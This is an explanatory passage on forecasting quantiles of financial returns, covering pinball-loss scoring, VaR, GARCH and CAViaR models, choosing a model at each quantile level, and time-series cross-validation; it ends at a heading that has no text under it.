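# Choosing or combining quantile forecasts of returns at different quantile levels

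## Quantile forecasts of returns and how they are scored

A quantile forecast of a return is a number below which the return should fall with a stated probability. Banks use these forecasts to decide how much capital to hold against large losses, and trading desks use them to set limits. Forecasts at several probabilities together outline the range of possible returns. Many models produce quantile forecasts, and their results sometimes differ widely. Engle and Manganelli (1999), in *CAViaR*, describe a 1995 exercise in which eight common methods gave risk estimates for the same portfolio that differed by a factor of more than 14.

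The forecaster has to choose one model or combine several. The best choice can differ across the distribution, because the model that best forecasts a one-in-a-hundred loss may not be the one that best forecasts an ordinary day's return.

### Returns, quantiles and Value-at-Risk

A return is the percentage change in a price over some period, most often a day. An index that closes at 4,000 and then at 3,920 has returned −2%. Many studies use the change in the logarithm of the price instead, which is nearly the same for small moves. Nobody knows tomorrow's return, but some values are more likely than others given what people know today, especially how volatile the market has been lately. The conditional distribution function F(r) gives the probability, based on today's information, that tomorrow's return will be r or less. This function changes from day to day because volatility comes in clusters.

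The quantile at level τ is the value q at which F(q) = τ, where F is the cumulative distribution function of the return. If a return follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1%, its 5% quantile is −1.64%, its 1% quantile is −2.33%, and its 50% quantile, the median, is zero. If the standard deviation triples, the 5% quantile drops to −4.93% and the median stays at zero.

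Value-at-Risk (VaR) is a low quantile of returns with its sign reversed, so a 5% quantile of −2% becomes a VaR of 2%. Much of the literature works with losses instead of returns and therefore uses "99% VaR" for the VaR given by the 1% quantile of returns. The Basel Committee, which sets the international standards for bank regulation, long based its capital rules for market risk on VaR at that level. It has since moved to expected shortfall, the average loss on the days when the return falls below the quantile, as Liu and Luger (2026) describe in *Quantile-based modeling of scale dynamics in financial returns*. Expected shortfall at the 2.5% level, which the Committee proposed, equals the average of all the quantiles below 2.5%, with the sign reversed. Liu and Luger approximate it by averaging quantile forecasts, so a bank that once needed one quantile can now use several.

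### The pinball loss

Quantile forecasts are hard to score because we observe the return but not the quantile. If a forecast puts the 5% quantile at −2%, a return of −3% does not show that the forecast was wrong, since one return in twenty should fall below a correct forecast.

The pinball loss gets round this by charging different prices for misses on the two sides. When the return lands above the forecast, the loss is τ times the distance between them. When it lands below, the loss is 1 − τ times the distance. For a 5% forecast of −2%:

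- a return of −3% misses by one point on the low side and costs 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 percentage points;
- a return of +1% misses by three points on the high side and costs 0.05 × 3 = 0.15.

The score penalizes each point of a low miss nineteen times as heavily as each point of a high miss. At the true quantile, low misses are also nineteen times rarer, so the two effects balance exactly.

Suppose the forecaster raises the forecast q by a tiny amount d. With probability F(q) the return lies below q, the miss grows by d, and the loss rises by (1 − τ)d. With probability 1 − F(q) the return lies above, the miss shrinks by d, and the loss falls by τd. The expected change is

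d × [(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q))] = d × [F(q) − τ].

The expected pinball loss falls as the forecast q rises while F(q) is less than τ, and increases once F(q) is greater than τ. It is therefore lowest where F(q) = τ, which defines the τ quantile. This argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a score strictly consistent for the quantile if reporting the true quantile gives a lower expected score than any other report. The pinball loss has this property for every distribution with a finite mean.

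The score should match the quantity being forecast. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared a "statistician", who knew the true conditional mean and forecast it, with a "pessimist", who forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Absolute error is twice the pinball loss at τ = 0.5, so it rewards forecasts of the median, and the statistician was forecasting the mean.

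Even a perfect forecast has a positive expected loss, and the size of that loss depends heavily on the quantile level. For a normally distributed return with a standard deviation of 1%, the true median has an expected pinball loss of about 0.40 percentage points, the true 5% quantile about 0.10, and the true 1% quantile about 0.027. It therefore makes sense to compare two models' losses at the same level over the same days, but not to compare a loss at the 1% level with a loss at the median.

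### Correct coverage is not low loss

The older way to judge a VaR forecast is to count exceedances, the days on which the return falls below the forecast. If a 5% forecast is right, exceedances should occur on about 5% of days, and a forecast that achieves this has correct coverage. Regulators sensibly base their checks on this count, but a forecast can have correct coverage and still be poor.

Suppose half the days in a market are calm, with a standard deviation of 1%, and half are stormy, with a standard deviation of 3%, and everyone knows each evening which kind comes next. One forecaster ignores this and issues a 5% quantile forecast of −3.85% every day. Returns fall below it on about 10% of stormy days and almost no calm ones, so the overall exceedance rate is the correct 5%. Another forecaster issues −1.64% before calm days and −4.93% before stormy ones, and also has an exceedance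 rate of 5%. The two have the same exceedance rate but different expected pinball losses, 0.263 percentage points for the constant forecast and 0.206 for the one that follows volatility, which is about 22% lower.

In the terminology of Nolde and Ziegel (2016), *Elicitability and backtesting*, the constant forecast is calibrated on average and the other forecast is conditionally calibrated, meaning that the probability of an exceedance is 5% given whatever the forecaster knew at the time. They argue that tests of whether a single forecasting procedure is correct are not suited to ranking several procedures, which requires average scores under a consistent loss.

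Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, measured the gap in a more realistic setting. They simulated returns whose volatility rises and falls as it does in stock markets, and compared a constant quantile forecast with one that used past returns. Both forecasts have the right exceedance rate when correctly specified. One day ahead, the forecast that used past returns had a mean score (the pinball loss, rescaled) 31% lower at the 1% level, 15% lower at 5% and 4% lower at 20%. Over 66 trading days, its advantage at the 1% level was only 2%, too small to distinguish from chance. So accounting for changes in volatility helps most far out in the tail and over short horizons, at least when only volatility changes.

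Even useless forecasts can have good coverage. Holzmann and Eulert point out that a forecaster could repeatedly issue 99 extremely cautious forecasts followed by one extremely reckless one and achieve an exceedance rate of almost exactly 1%.

The published version of *CAViaR* (Engle and Manganelli, 2004) includes a milder example from real data. It fits four models to daily S&P 500 returns and tests them on the next 500 days, when a correct forecast at the 1% quantile level should have had about five exceedances. The "adaptive" model, which makes the forecast sharply more cautious after an exceedance and relaxes it slightly after every other day, had six, and the other three had eight or nine. The adaptive model was the best of the four by this count, but its pinball loss over the fitting period was 7 to 11% higher than the others'. It was also the only one that failed, at the 1% significance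 level, a test of whether earlier exceedances and the forecasts themselves could predict the next exceedance.

### Scoring a whole distribution

A forecast of the entire distribution needs a score that covers all levels at once, usually the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It is usually defined as the squared gap between the forecast distribution function and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the realised return, integrated over all possible returns. A more useful form here is twice the pinball loss integrated over all quantile levels from 0 to 1. Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* that the two forms are equal, and trace the identity to a 2007 paper by Laio and Tamea. With forecasts at only a few dozen levels, summing the pinball losses gives an approximation.

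The identity also shows why the CRPS is a weak guide to tail risk. Pinball losses are small in the tails, so the tails contribute little to the score. For a correct normal forecast, all the levels below 5% together contribute about 1% of the expected CRPS. A model could therefore have the best CRPS of any candidate and still be a bad choice for Value-at-Risk.

### The usual candidates

Four kinds of model turn up again and again, and they differ mostly in how much they assume about the distribution.

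Historical simulation uses the sample quantile of past returns, for example those of the last 250 days, as the forecast for tomorrow. It needs no assumption about the shape of the return distribution, but it gives equal weight to every day in the window and none to earlier days, so the forecast can jump when one very bad day drops out. In *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation*, Pritsker (2001) found that the basic version responds too slowly to changes in risk, and noted that many large institutions relied on such methods.

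GARCH models forecast the volatility first. In the simplest version, the variance follows σₜ² = ω + γrₜ₋₁² + βσₜ₋₁², so a large return yesterday, up or down, raises the variance today. The quantile forecast is then σₜ times a fixed quantile of a standard distribution, such as the normal or Student's t, which allows more extreme returns. *Using quantile time series and historical simulation to forecast financial risk* (Gerlach, Naimoli and Storti, 2025) describes a popular hybrid, filtered historical simulation, which instead takes the quantile from past returns after dividing each by its estimated volatility.

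CAViaR, short for conditional autoregressive value at risk, models the quantile directly, without modelling the whole distribution. In one version, today's quantile is the sum of a constant, a multiple of yesterday's quantile and a multiple of the absolute value of yesterday's return. Engle and Manganelli estimate a separate set of coefficients for each quantile level by minimising the pinball loss at that level.

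Linear quantile regression also minimises the pinball loss separately at each quantile level, but it models the quantile as a weighted sum of predictors the forecaster chooses, such as recent volatility, an interest rate or a valuation ratio. The weights can differ between levels, so a predictor can matter at the 5% level but not at the median.

### One model, several models or an average

Suppose a forecaster has three candidate models and has used cross-validation to estimate each one's pinball loss at three quantile levels, on returns not used to fit it. The table gives invented losses, in percentage points, each with an invented forecast for tomorrow. The last three rows show the forecasts the forecaster would use under three policies.

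| Invented figures | 1% level | 5% level | 50% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH with t errors | loss 0.031; forecast −2.9% | loss 0.115; forecast −1.9% | loss 0.402; forecast 0.00% |
| CAViaR | loss 0.034; forecast −2.7% | loss 0.110; forecast −2.0% | loss 0.408; forecast +0.03% |
| Linear quantile regression | loss 0.040; forecast −2.2% | loss 0.119; forecast −1.5% | loss 0.398; forecast +0.09% |
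| *Selection by level* | −2.9% (GARCH) | −2.0% (CAViaR) | +0.09% (regression) |
| *One model throughout* | −2.9% (GARCH) | −1.9% (GARCH) | 0.00% (GARCH) |
| *Equal average* | −2.6% | −1.8% | +0.04% |

Selection by level uses the forecast from whichever model has the lowest estimated loss at each quantile level, which here means using all three models. A forecaster who wanted one model for every level would choose GARCH, which has the lowest total loss, 0.548, although it ranks first at only one level. The equal average does not depend on the losses.

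Combining forecasts generally means taking a weighted average of the candidates' forecasts of the same quantile, and the simplest combination weights them equally. The weights may be common, with one weight per model for all levels, or level-specific, so that GARCH could have a large weight at 1% and a small one at the median. Fakoor and colleagues call these the coarse and medium forms of aggregation. Both kinds of selection are extreme cases of weighting. Using one model throughout gives that model a common weight of 1 and the rest 0, and selection by level does the same separately at each level. Selection by level allows more freedom, but it has drawbacks, for instance that forecasts taken from different models may cross, with the 1% forecast above the 5% one.

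In the table, selection by level lowers the total loss by less than 2%, from 0.548 to 0.539, and even that depends on estimates that may be wrong. In Engle and Manganelli's study, a version of CAViaR that reacts differently to gains and losses had the lowest pinball loss in the fitting period at both the 1% and 5% levels for General Motors, IBM and the S&P 500. This version has more coefficients than its nearest rival, which is a special case of it, so it could hardly have fit worse. Over the next 500 days of IBM returns, its 5% forecasts had exceedances on 7.4% of days, which Engle and Manganelli attributed to overfitting.

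## Why a model can be accurate at one level and poor at another

Recent volatility often matters a great deal for the 5% quantile of returns and hardly at all for the median. A single correct model can produce this pattern, so the two levels don't necessarily need different models. Using different models helps only if their errors vary with the level, so that one model is more accurate than another at 5% but less accurate at 50%.

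### Predictors that matter at some levels only

Many models of returns, including the usual GARCH models one day ahead, have a location-scale form:

Q(τ) = μ + σ·q(τ).

Here μ is the mean of the distribution of tomorrow's return, σ is its volatility, and q(τ) is the τ quantile of a fixed shape with mean zero and variance one, such as the standard normal. News can change μ and σ but not the shape.

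If returns are normally distributed with a mean of zero, doubling volatility from 1% to 2% moves the 5% quantile from −1.645% to −3.29% and the 95% quantile from 1.645% to 3.29%, while the median stays at zero. Regressing each quantile on volatility would give slopes of −1.645 at the 5% level, zero at the median and 1.645 at the 95% level, even though one model accounts for all three.

Hua and Manzan derive the general version in *Forecasting the Return Distribution Using High-Frequency Volatility Measures*. If volatility depends on a predictor X through σ = δ₀ + δ₁X, the slope of the τ quantile on X is δ₁q(τ). If X also moves the centre, through μ = a + bX, the slope becomes b + δ₁q(τ), and the two effects can cancel in one tail. With b = 1.645 and δ₁ = 1, the slope is 3.29 at the 95% level, 1.645 at the median and zero at 5%. The predictor appears to affect the right tail but not the left,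 even though the model is still location-scale.

The best-known evidence comes from Cenesizoglu and Timmermann (2008), *Is the Distribution of Stock Returns Predictable?* They ran quantile regressions of stock returns on a broad set of economic variables, adding the previous period's quantile and the size of the previous return, much as CAViaR does. They often could not predict the mean, but they found clearer predictability in other parts of the distribution, especially the right tail. This shows where the variables carry information, but not that a forecaster needs separate models for the right and left tails.

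*Predictable return distributions* (Pedersen, 2010) extended their work to bonds, using monthly US data from May 1941 to December 2008, nine predictors and eleven quantile levels from 5% to 95%. For stock returns, eight of the nine predictors had a significant slope at one or more levels, but only the recent variance of stock returns had slopes that differed significantly between levels. The other predictors mostly shifted the whole distribution, if they had any effect. For five-year Treasury bonds, the slopes of seven predictors differed between levels.

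Even those differences do not rule out a location-scale model. A higher Treasury-bill rate lowered the low quantiles of bond returns, raised the high ones and left the median almost unchanged, which amounts to a rise in volatility. Higher inflation lowered the low quantiles a lot, the median somewhat and the high quantiles hardly at all. Pedersen interprets this as a more negatively skewed distribution, but a lower μ and a higher σ would give much the same pattern.

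A predictor's value can also vary by level without changing which model is best. In Holzmann and Eulert's simulation, tracking volatility helped far more at the 1% level than at 20%, but the forecast that tracked it was best at both. One predictor can therefore be useful at several levels. *Changing Risk-Return Profiles* (2018), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that realised volatility, especially that of financial stocks, strongly predicts the distribution of future stock returns in real-time tests on data since the 1920s.

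### A model that is wrong in different directions

Suppose daily returns follow a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1%. Compared with a normal distribution of the same variance, it has more very small and very large moves and fewer in between. A forecaster knows the variance exactly but assumes the distribution is normal. The table compares this forecaster's quantiles with the true ones. The last two columns show the percentage by which expected pinball loss exceeds that of the true quantile, first for the normal model and then for a rival that has the right t shape but overstates volatility by 10%.

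| Level | True quantile | Normal forecast | Returns below normal forecast | Extra loss, normal | Extra loss, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.52% | −0.67% | 19.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 5% | −1.51% | −1.645% | 4.0% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 2.5% | −1.96% | −1.96% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| 1% | −2.65% | −2.33% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The normal forecast is too extreme at 5%, right at 2.5% and not extreme enough at 1%, where exceedances occur 50% more often than they should. The forecaster already has the correct volatility, so a better estimate of it cannot help. Raising σ would correct the 1% forecast but make the forecasts at the other levels worse.

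Which of the two models is better depends on the quantile level. The normal model is better at 2.5% and slightly better at 5%, while the rival is better at 1% and 25%. A bank that moved from the 2.5% level to the 1% level would have reason to change models, even if the market had not changed.

The extra losses are small because the pinball loss is flat near its minimum. Adding up its rate of change, F(q) − τ, from the true quantile q* to the forecast q gives an extra expected loss of about

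½ · f(q*) · (q − q*)²,

where f is the density of returns. Halving the miss cuts the extra loss to about a quarter. So a model can have a visibly wrong quantile and still lose to a better model by only a percent or two, which makes such reversals hard to detect in a few years of returns.

### What goes wrong in models of returns

Skewness is another source of such errors, besides tail thickness. A symmetric distribution misses it and may then fit one tail at the expense of the other. Hua and Manzan compared GARCH models of S&P 500 futures returns that shared the same volatility equation but assumed different distribution shapes. One took its shape from the model's own past errors, as filtered historical simulation does, and the others assumed a normal or a t distribution. One day ahead, the model using past errors was significantly more accurate than both others at the 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%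 levels, but there was no significant difference at any level below the median. The t distribution, the usual remedy for fat tails, did not help from 2000 to 2009, the period studied.

The skewness of returns may change. Giordani and Halling, in *Valuation ratios and shape predictability in the distribution of stock returns*, found that returns over horizons such as 12 and 24 months are roughly symmetric when valuations are low and negatively skewed when valuations are high. A location-scale model cannot capture this change, however well it estimates μ and σ, because the shape of its distribution is fixed. If that shape is an average of the two, the model's left-tail forecasts will be too mild when valuations are high and too extreme when they are low.

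Volatility also tends to rise more after a fall in prices than after an equal gain, a pattern known as the leverage effect. *Forecasting the Stock Return Distribution Using Macro-Finance Variables* (Zhao, 2013) gives an example from a stochastic volatility model, in which volatility has its own random shocks. When shocks to returns and shocks to volatility have a correlation of −0.6, expected volatility is 60% higher after a negative return shock of 1.5 standard deviations than after a positive one of the same size. A symmetric GARCH model responds equally to both, so it underestimates risk after falls. Over several days the effect also produces skewness, since early losses make further large moves more likely.

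Some predictors seem to affect only one tail. *The Impact of Tail Risk on Stock Market Returns* (Chevapatrakul, Xu and Yao, 2018) found that the risk of extreme events strongly predicts the lower quantiles of stock market returns up to a year ahead but has no association with the upper ones. A model that lets this risk affect only σ would widen both tails when only the lower one should move. Zhao describes many macroeconomic and financial variables in the literature as useful for one tail but not for the entire distribution.

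Two models can also swap ranks between quantile levels when each is correct given the information it uses. Suppose one model tracks volatility but leaves out a small daily drift in prices, and another includes the drift but doesn't track volatility. The first will do better at the 1% level and the second at the median. Because they use different information, a model that used both the drift and the volatility would beat each of them.

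### Realised volatility against GARCH

Hua and Manzan provide the most detailed evidence on returns, with tests at twelve levels from 1% to 99%. They used five-minute prices of S&P 500 and 30-year Treasury bond futures from January 1990 to September 2009. For each day they computed realised volatility from the sum of squared five-minute returns, which measures that day's volatility without a GARCH equation. For each level they ran a separate quantile regression of returns on the latest day's realised volatility and its averages over the past 5 and 22 days. They refitted the models on a rolling window of about ten years and tested them on 2,419 days starting in January 2000.

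The main benchmark for stocks was GJR-GARCH, which adds a term to the GARCH variance equation that applies only after a negative shock. Both this model and the plain GARCH model in the table below take the shape of their forecast distribution from past errors. The table shows t-statistics for the difference in average pinball loss between one-day-ahead forecasts. Negative values mean the first model named had the lower loss, and values beyond ±1.645 are significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

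| S&P 500 futures, one day ahead | 1% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GJR against plain GARCH | −0.44 | −2.70 | −1.39 | +1.88 | −4.49 | −3.26 | −1.69 |
| Realised volatility against plain GARCH | +0.23 | −2.82 | −1.86 | +1.76 | −3.69 | −3.30 | −1.96 |
| Realised volatility against GJR | +0.44 | −1.01 | −0.96 | +0.53 | −1.98 | −2.23 | −0.93 |
| Realised volatility with asymmetric terms against GJR | +0.32 | −1.19 | −2.02 | −1.31 | −2.69 | −2.56 | −1.19 |

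In the first two rows, the ranking of the models reverses between quantile levels. Plain GARCH is less accurate than both rivals at the 5% level and in the right tail, but more accurate than both at the 40% level. Against GJR, the realised volatility model keeps a significant advantage only in the right tail. This limits its value to a risk manager, because Value-at-Risk uses levels in the left tail. At the 1% level, none of the four comparisons is close to significant.

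The trading-day measure of realised volatility leaves out overnight moves, so Hua and Manzan also tried adding the squared overnight return. The version with this addition beat GJR at the 1% level, with a t-statistic of −1.80, but had no significant advantage in the right tail, where the basic version did best. A forecaster selecting by level might well use the overnight measure at 1% and leave it out at 90%. But the evidence is thin, because the study makes 360 comparisons for each asset (ten such models, twelve levels and three horizons), and chance alone would produce about 18 significant results in each direction if all the models were equally good.

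The gains in the right tail look more solid because they appear at neighbouring levels and with several measures of volatility. A plausible explanation is that GJR rescales a distribution whose shape changes only slowly, as the rolling window moves, whereas separate regressions at each level let the shape change daily. For days that turned out to have large moves, the realised volatility model had forecast a distribution that was wider in the middle and narrower in the tails than those from the GARCH models. Its 90% intervals were 3.90 percentage points wide on average, compared with 4.18 for GJR, and still contained 90% of returns.

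Estimating separate coefficients at every quantile level was not enough to make forecasts accurate. Hua and Manzan's regressions kept this flexibility when the absolute daily return and its averages replaced realised volatility, but their one-day-ahead forecasts were significantly less accurate than GJR's at nine of the twelve levels.

The bond results also differ by level, though they are weaker. For one-day-ahead forecasts, the basic realised volatility model was more accurate than plain GARCH at the 1% level (t-statistic −1.78) and less accurate at the 40% and 99% levels (t-statistics +1.83 and +1.67). The two models did not differ significantly at the other nine levels.

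### Economic indicators in the tails

Economic data other than returns show a similar concentration of gains. Manzan, in *Forecasting the distribution of economic variables in a data-rich environment*, forecast US industrial production, employment and two measures of inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, with 438 monthly forecasts from 1975 to 2011. The benchmark was an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past, with volatility that changes over time. Manzan compared it with quantile regressions that also used 143 economic indicators. These regressions either condensed the indicators into a few common factors or used LASSO, a method that drops most of the predictors, to select indicators separately at each quantile level.

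For production and employment, the indicators helped mainly in the tails and at the longer horizons. The models with common factors did best at levels below 40%. Manzan found no significant role for the indicators at the centre, and suggests that they may give early signs of changes in uncertainty that the benchmark misses. But the LASSO forecasts of employment a year ahead beat the benchmark at every level. For inflation, the benchmark was hard to beat, except for consumer prices six months ahead.

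LASSO also chose different indicators at different levels. Measures of savings, for example, were among the top predictors of employment only at high quantiles. This may reflect real differences in what drives good and bad outcomes, or LASSO's choices may just be unstable because so many of the series are correlated.

If one model is more accurate than another in the tails and equally accurate at the centre, a forecaster can use it at every level without losing accuracy. Most of Manzan's results for production and employment are of this kind. Forecasters have reason to use different models at different levels when the ranking of the models reverses between levels, as it does for plain GARCH in the S&P 500 data.

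### Would one better model remove the need to switch?

If a model has the whole conditional distribution right, no rival with the same information can beat it at any quantile level. In principle, then, reversals in the ranking of models between levels are symptoms of bad models, and the forecaster should fix the model instead of switching models from one level to the next.

In the invented example, replacing the normal shape with the t shape while keeping the correct variance makes the model best at every level. Similar repairs work quite well for one-day S&P 500 returns. The realised volatility model is significantly better than plain GARCH at the 5% level and significantly worse at 40%, but neither difference is significant against GJR. Adding terms for the sign and size of the latest return to the realised volatility model makes its forecasts at least as good as GJR's, within sampling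 error, at all twelve levels. A forecaster who had only these models could reasonably use this extended model at every level.

But the repair does not hold at longer horizons. Two days ahead, the same improved model beat GJR at the 1% level (t-statistic −2.04) and at every level from 70% up, but lost at the 40% level (+2.80). Five days ahead, it was significantly worse at 20%, 30% and 40%, and was not significantly better at any level. A repair for one asset also does not carry over to another. GJR improved on plain GARCH for stocks, but the two were about equally accurate for bonds.

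Another approach is to use a model that doesn't assume a fixed shape for the distribution. Baruník, Hronec and Tobek (2024), in *Forecasting stock return distributions around the globe with quantile neural networks*, feed many company and market predictors into a neural network that forecasts quantiles, then join the quantiles into a smooth distribution. Such a model can represent fat tails and asymmetry without anyone specifying them in advance. But it has far more parameters to estimate, and CAViaR's forecasts for IBM suffered from overfitting despite that model's flexibility.

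Zhao found a similar problem with monthly S&P 500 returns from 1950 to 2011. A single quantile regression with all the macroeconomic and financial predictors produced significantly worse forecasts than a combination of regressions with one such predictor each, even though the single regression should have captured any information the predictors contained about either tail. Adding information to a single model can increase estimation error enough to outweigh the benefit, so a forecaster may do better with several small models, even if each is inaccurate at some quantile levels.

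## Choosing a model for each level by cross-validation

A forecaster with several imperfect models can use past returns to choose one for each quantile level. The loss on the data used for fitting is a poor guide, because extra coefficients improve the fit whether or not they improve the forecasts. For example, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, simulated 300 observations from a linear model and estimated its 90% quantile by quantile regression. About 10% of new outcomes fell above the estimate with one predictor, as they should, but more than 20% did with 90 predictors, although the model had the correct form. Cross-validation deals with this by scoring each model on data not used to fit it.

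### The procedure

Selection by level takes six steps.

1. Fix the quantile levels and the candidate models.
2. Split the past returns into training and validation sets, in several different ways.
3. Fit every candidate on each training set, and forecast every quantile for each day in the matching validation set.
4. At each level, average each candidate's pinball loss over all the validation days.
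5. At each level, choose the candidate with the lowest average.
6. Refit the chosen candidates on all the data, and use each one at the levels where it won.

In symbols, the estimated loss of model m at level τ is

L(m, τ) = (1/n) Σₜ ρ_τ(rₜ − qₘ,ₜ(τ)),

where n is the number of validation days, rₜ is the return on day t, and qₘ,ₜ(τ) is the model's forecast for that day from a fit that left the day out. The function ρ_τ is the pinball loss at level τ. The forecaster uses the model m that minimises L(m, τ), and repeats the minimisation for each τ.

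All candidates should be scored on the same validation days. At the 1% level, a single crash can make up a large part of the average loss, so a model that wasn't scored on that day would have an unfair advantage. A candidate includes its estimation window as well as its equation, so GARCH fitted on the last two years and GARCH fitted on the last ten are two candidates. If the two-year version wins, step 6 should refit it on the latest two years, because that is the version the forecaster validated.

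### Why the score must match the level

In the earlier example with t-distributed returns, the model that wrongly assumed a normal distribution still forecast the 2.5% quantile better than the model that had the right shape but overstated volatility by 10%.

No general-purpose score would reveal this. Both models forecast a mean of zero, so their squared errors are identical. The rival's expected log-likelihood is higher by about 0.08 a day, or 20 over a trading year, an overwhelming margin. Its CRPS is also lower. Both scores rank the model that is better over most of the distribution first, so a forecaster who relied on either would use the rival at every level, including 2.5%. Likelihood also cannot be computed for CAViaR or linear quantile regression, which forecast single quantiles rather than a density.

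The forecaster has more freedom in fitting the models than in scoring them. *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) compared two ways of training a separate model for each of three quantile levels. The first minimised the pinball loss at the target level only. The second also trained on nearby levels, and used validation to choose how wide a range to include. The second did as well or better in every case. Nearby levels provide information about the target quantile, which is likely to help most in the tails, where few returns fall.

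### Ways to split a return series

K-fold cross-validation assigns the days at random to K groups, often five or ten. Each group serves once as the validation set while the other groups form the training set. Leave-one-out cross-validation puts each day in its own group. Blocked cross-validation uses runs of consecutive days as the groups, and the forecaster may also drop some days on either side of the validation block from the training set. Rolling-origin validation, which traders call walk-forward testing, uses only days before the validation set for training. The training window either expands over time or keeps a fixed length and moves forward.

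The table shows these schemes applied to ten years of daily returns, or about 2,500 days. Both rolling schemes start with five years of training data and refit every six months.

| Scheme | Average training days | Days scored | Expected exceedances at 1% | Trains on later returns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10-fold | 2,250 | 2,500 | 25 | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | 2,499 | 2,500 | 25 | Yes |
| Ten blocks, 100-day gaps | about 2,070 | 2,500 | 25 | Yes |
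| Rolling origin, expanding | about 1,810 | 1,250 | 12 or 13 | No |
| Rolling origin, fixed | 1,250 | 1,250 | 12 or 13 | No |

*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) describes a conflict between training on enough data, testing on all of it, and never using the future to forecast the past. Rolling-origin validation never uses the future, but it leaves less data for training and tests on only part of the sample. This is a serious drawback for tail quantiles, because a dozen exceedances are very little evidence for ranking several models at the 1% level.

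Short training sets also bias validation toward models with few coefficients. A model with many coefficients needs more data, so it may lose in validation on five years of returns and yet be the better choice for a forecaster who will refit on ten. An expanding window reduces this bias. A fixed window makes it worse but discards old returns, which helps if the market has changed. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* notes that a theory for stationary series, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, cannot quantify that benefit. Neither kind of window is better for returns in general, so it makes sense to include both as candidates and score them on the same days. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026) compares an expanding window with a 252-day window in this way for eleven stocks.

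### What volatility clustering does to random folds

Random folds assume that a held-out day is unrelated to the days around it. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) explains that this assumption fails for solar power because the weather changes little from one hour to the next, so under a random split the model trains on hours almost identical to those in the test set. Volatility likewise changes little from one trading day to the next.

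Random cross-validation can choose the worse model by a wide margin, as an invented example shows. Suppose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% in calm months and 3% in stormy ones, and each month is equally likely to be either, regardless of the month before. One candidate always forecasts −3.85% for the 5% quantile. The other estimates a separate standard deviation for every month and uses last month's estimate to forecast the coming month. Under random 10-fold cross-validation, about nine-tenths of the days in a held-out day's own month are in the training set, so the monthly model can estimate that month's standard deviation almost exactly. Its validation loss is about 0.206 percentage points, compared with 0.263 for the constant forecast. In real use, it must use the previous month's estimate, which is wrong half the time, and its loss rises to 0.323. Rolling-origin validation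 would choose the constant forecast, because it makes the monthly model forecast each month from the month before.

The harm from random folds depends on the candidate models. A GARCH model with three or four coefficients is too simple to fit particular months, so random folds exaggerate its accuracy very little. They exaggerate accuracy more for methods that can fit short stretches of the sample, such as regressions on many slow-moving predictors or large neural networks. Random folds are therefore most likely to mislead when the choice is between a rigid model and a flexible one.

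GARCH and CAViaR raise a practical problem instead, because each day's forecast depends on the day before and so the fitting needs an unbroken series. Christoph Bergmeir points out in his part of *Forecasting* (2020) that many forecasting methods work through a series step by step and are hard to use with withheld values. The forecaster can keep every return in the recursion and exclude the held-out days only from the loss that the fitting minimises. But the held-out returns still affect the fit through the forecasts for later days.

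Holding out blocks of days reduces the leak, since most held-out days are no longer next to training days. Gaps around the blocks reduce it further, but they have to be long enough for shocks to volatility to fade. If a shock decays by 2% a day, half of it remains after 34 days and 13% after 100. Even with a long gap, the training data still includes days after the block. A model validated on 2007 may have been trained on data from 2008, so its 1% forecast may be much more cautious than anyone's would have been at the time.

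### Returns over several days

Overlap causes a separate problem when the forecaster predicts returns over several days. The five-day return starting on Monday shares four of its five days with the one starting on Tuesday. With random 10-fold cross-validation, at least one of a held-out return's two immediate neighbours is in the training set about 99% of the time. With leave-one-out cross-validation, both are always in the training set, except at the two ends of the sample, where a return has only one neighbour.

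Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, worked out the size of the resulting error for linear forecasts scored by squared error. A model's loss on its own training data is too low, and a selection criterion has to add a penalty for the number of coefficients k. For forecasts one step ahead with constant error variance, the right penalty is proportional to k. For forecasts h steps ahead, overlapping errors increase it. In Hansen's example, the predictors have autocorrelation ρ from one period to the next, and k becomes

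k × [1 + 2 Σⱼ ρʲ(1 − j/h)], with j running from 1 to h − 1.

For five-day returns, the bracket is about 4.3 when ρ = 0.9 and approaches 5 as ρ approaches 1. Many predictors of returns, such as interest rates and valuation ratios, have daily autocorrelations very close to 1. Leave-one-out cross-validation in effect applies the one-step penalty, so it chooses models with too many predictors.

Hansen's remedy is to also leave out the h − 1 observations on either side of the held-out one. This removes every training return that shares a day with the held-out return, and makes the criterion an approximately unbiased estimate of the mean squared forecast error. The paper is preliminary and its proofs are sketches. The exact factor may differ for the pinball loss, but the returns overlap in the same way whatever the score, so the remedy should still work.

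In rolling-origin validation, the forecaster only has to keep track of when each outcome becomes known. A five-day return that starts on Thursday is not known until the following Thursday, so a model trained the next day, Friday, cannot use it. *Calibration Bets on the Past* (2026), which forecasts five-day returns, assigns each observation to the training, validation or test period by the last day of its outcome. The 64 days of past data used for each forecast may extend into the earlier period, since a forecaster would have had them. *Information Flow and Market Risk* instead leaves a gap of h days before each test period.

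Gaps use up data quickly when the horizon is long. *HODL Strategy or Fantasy?* (2025), a study of cryptocurrency returns over many horizons, uses three folds with gaps between them, or two if three would leave any horizon with fewer than two valid splits.

### When ordinary K-fold is valid

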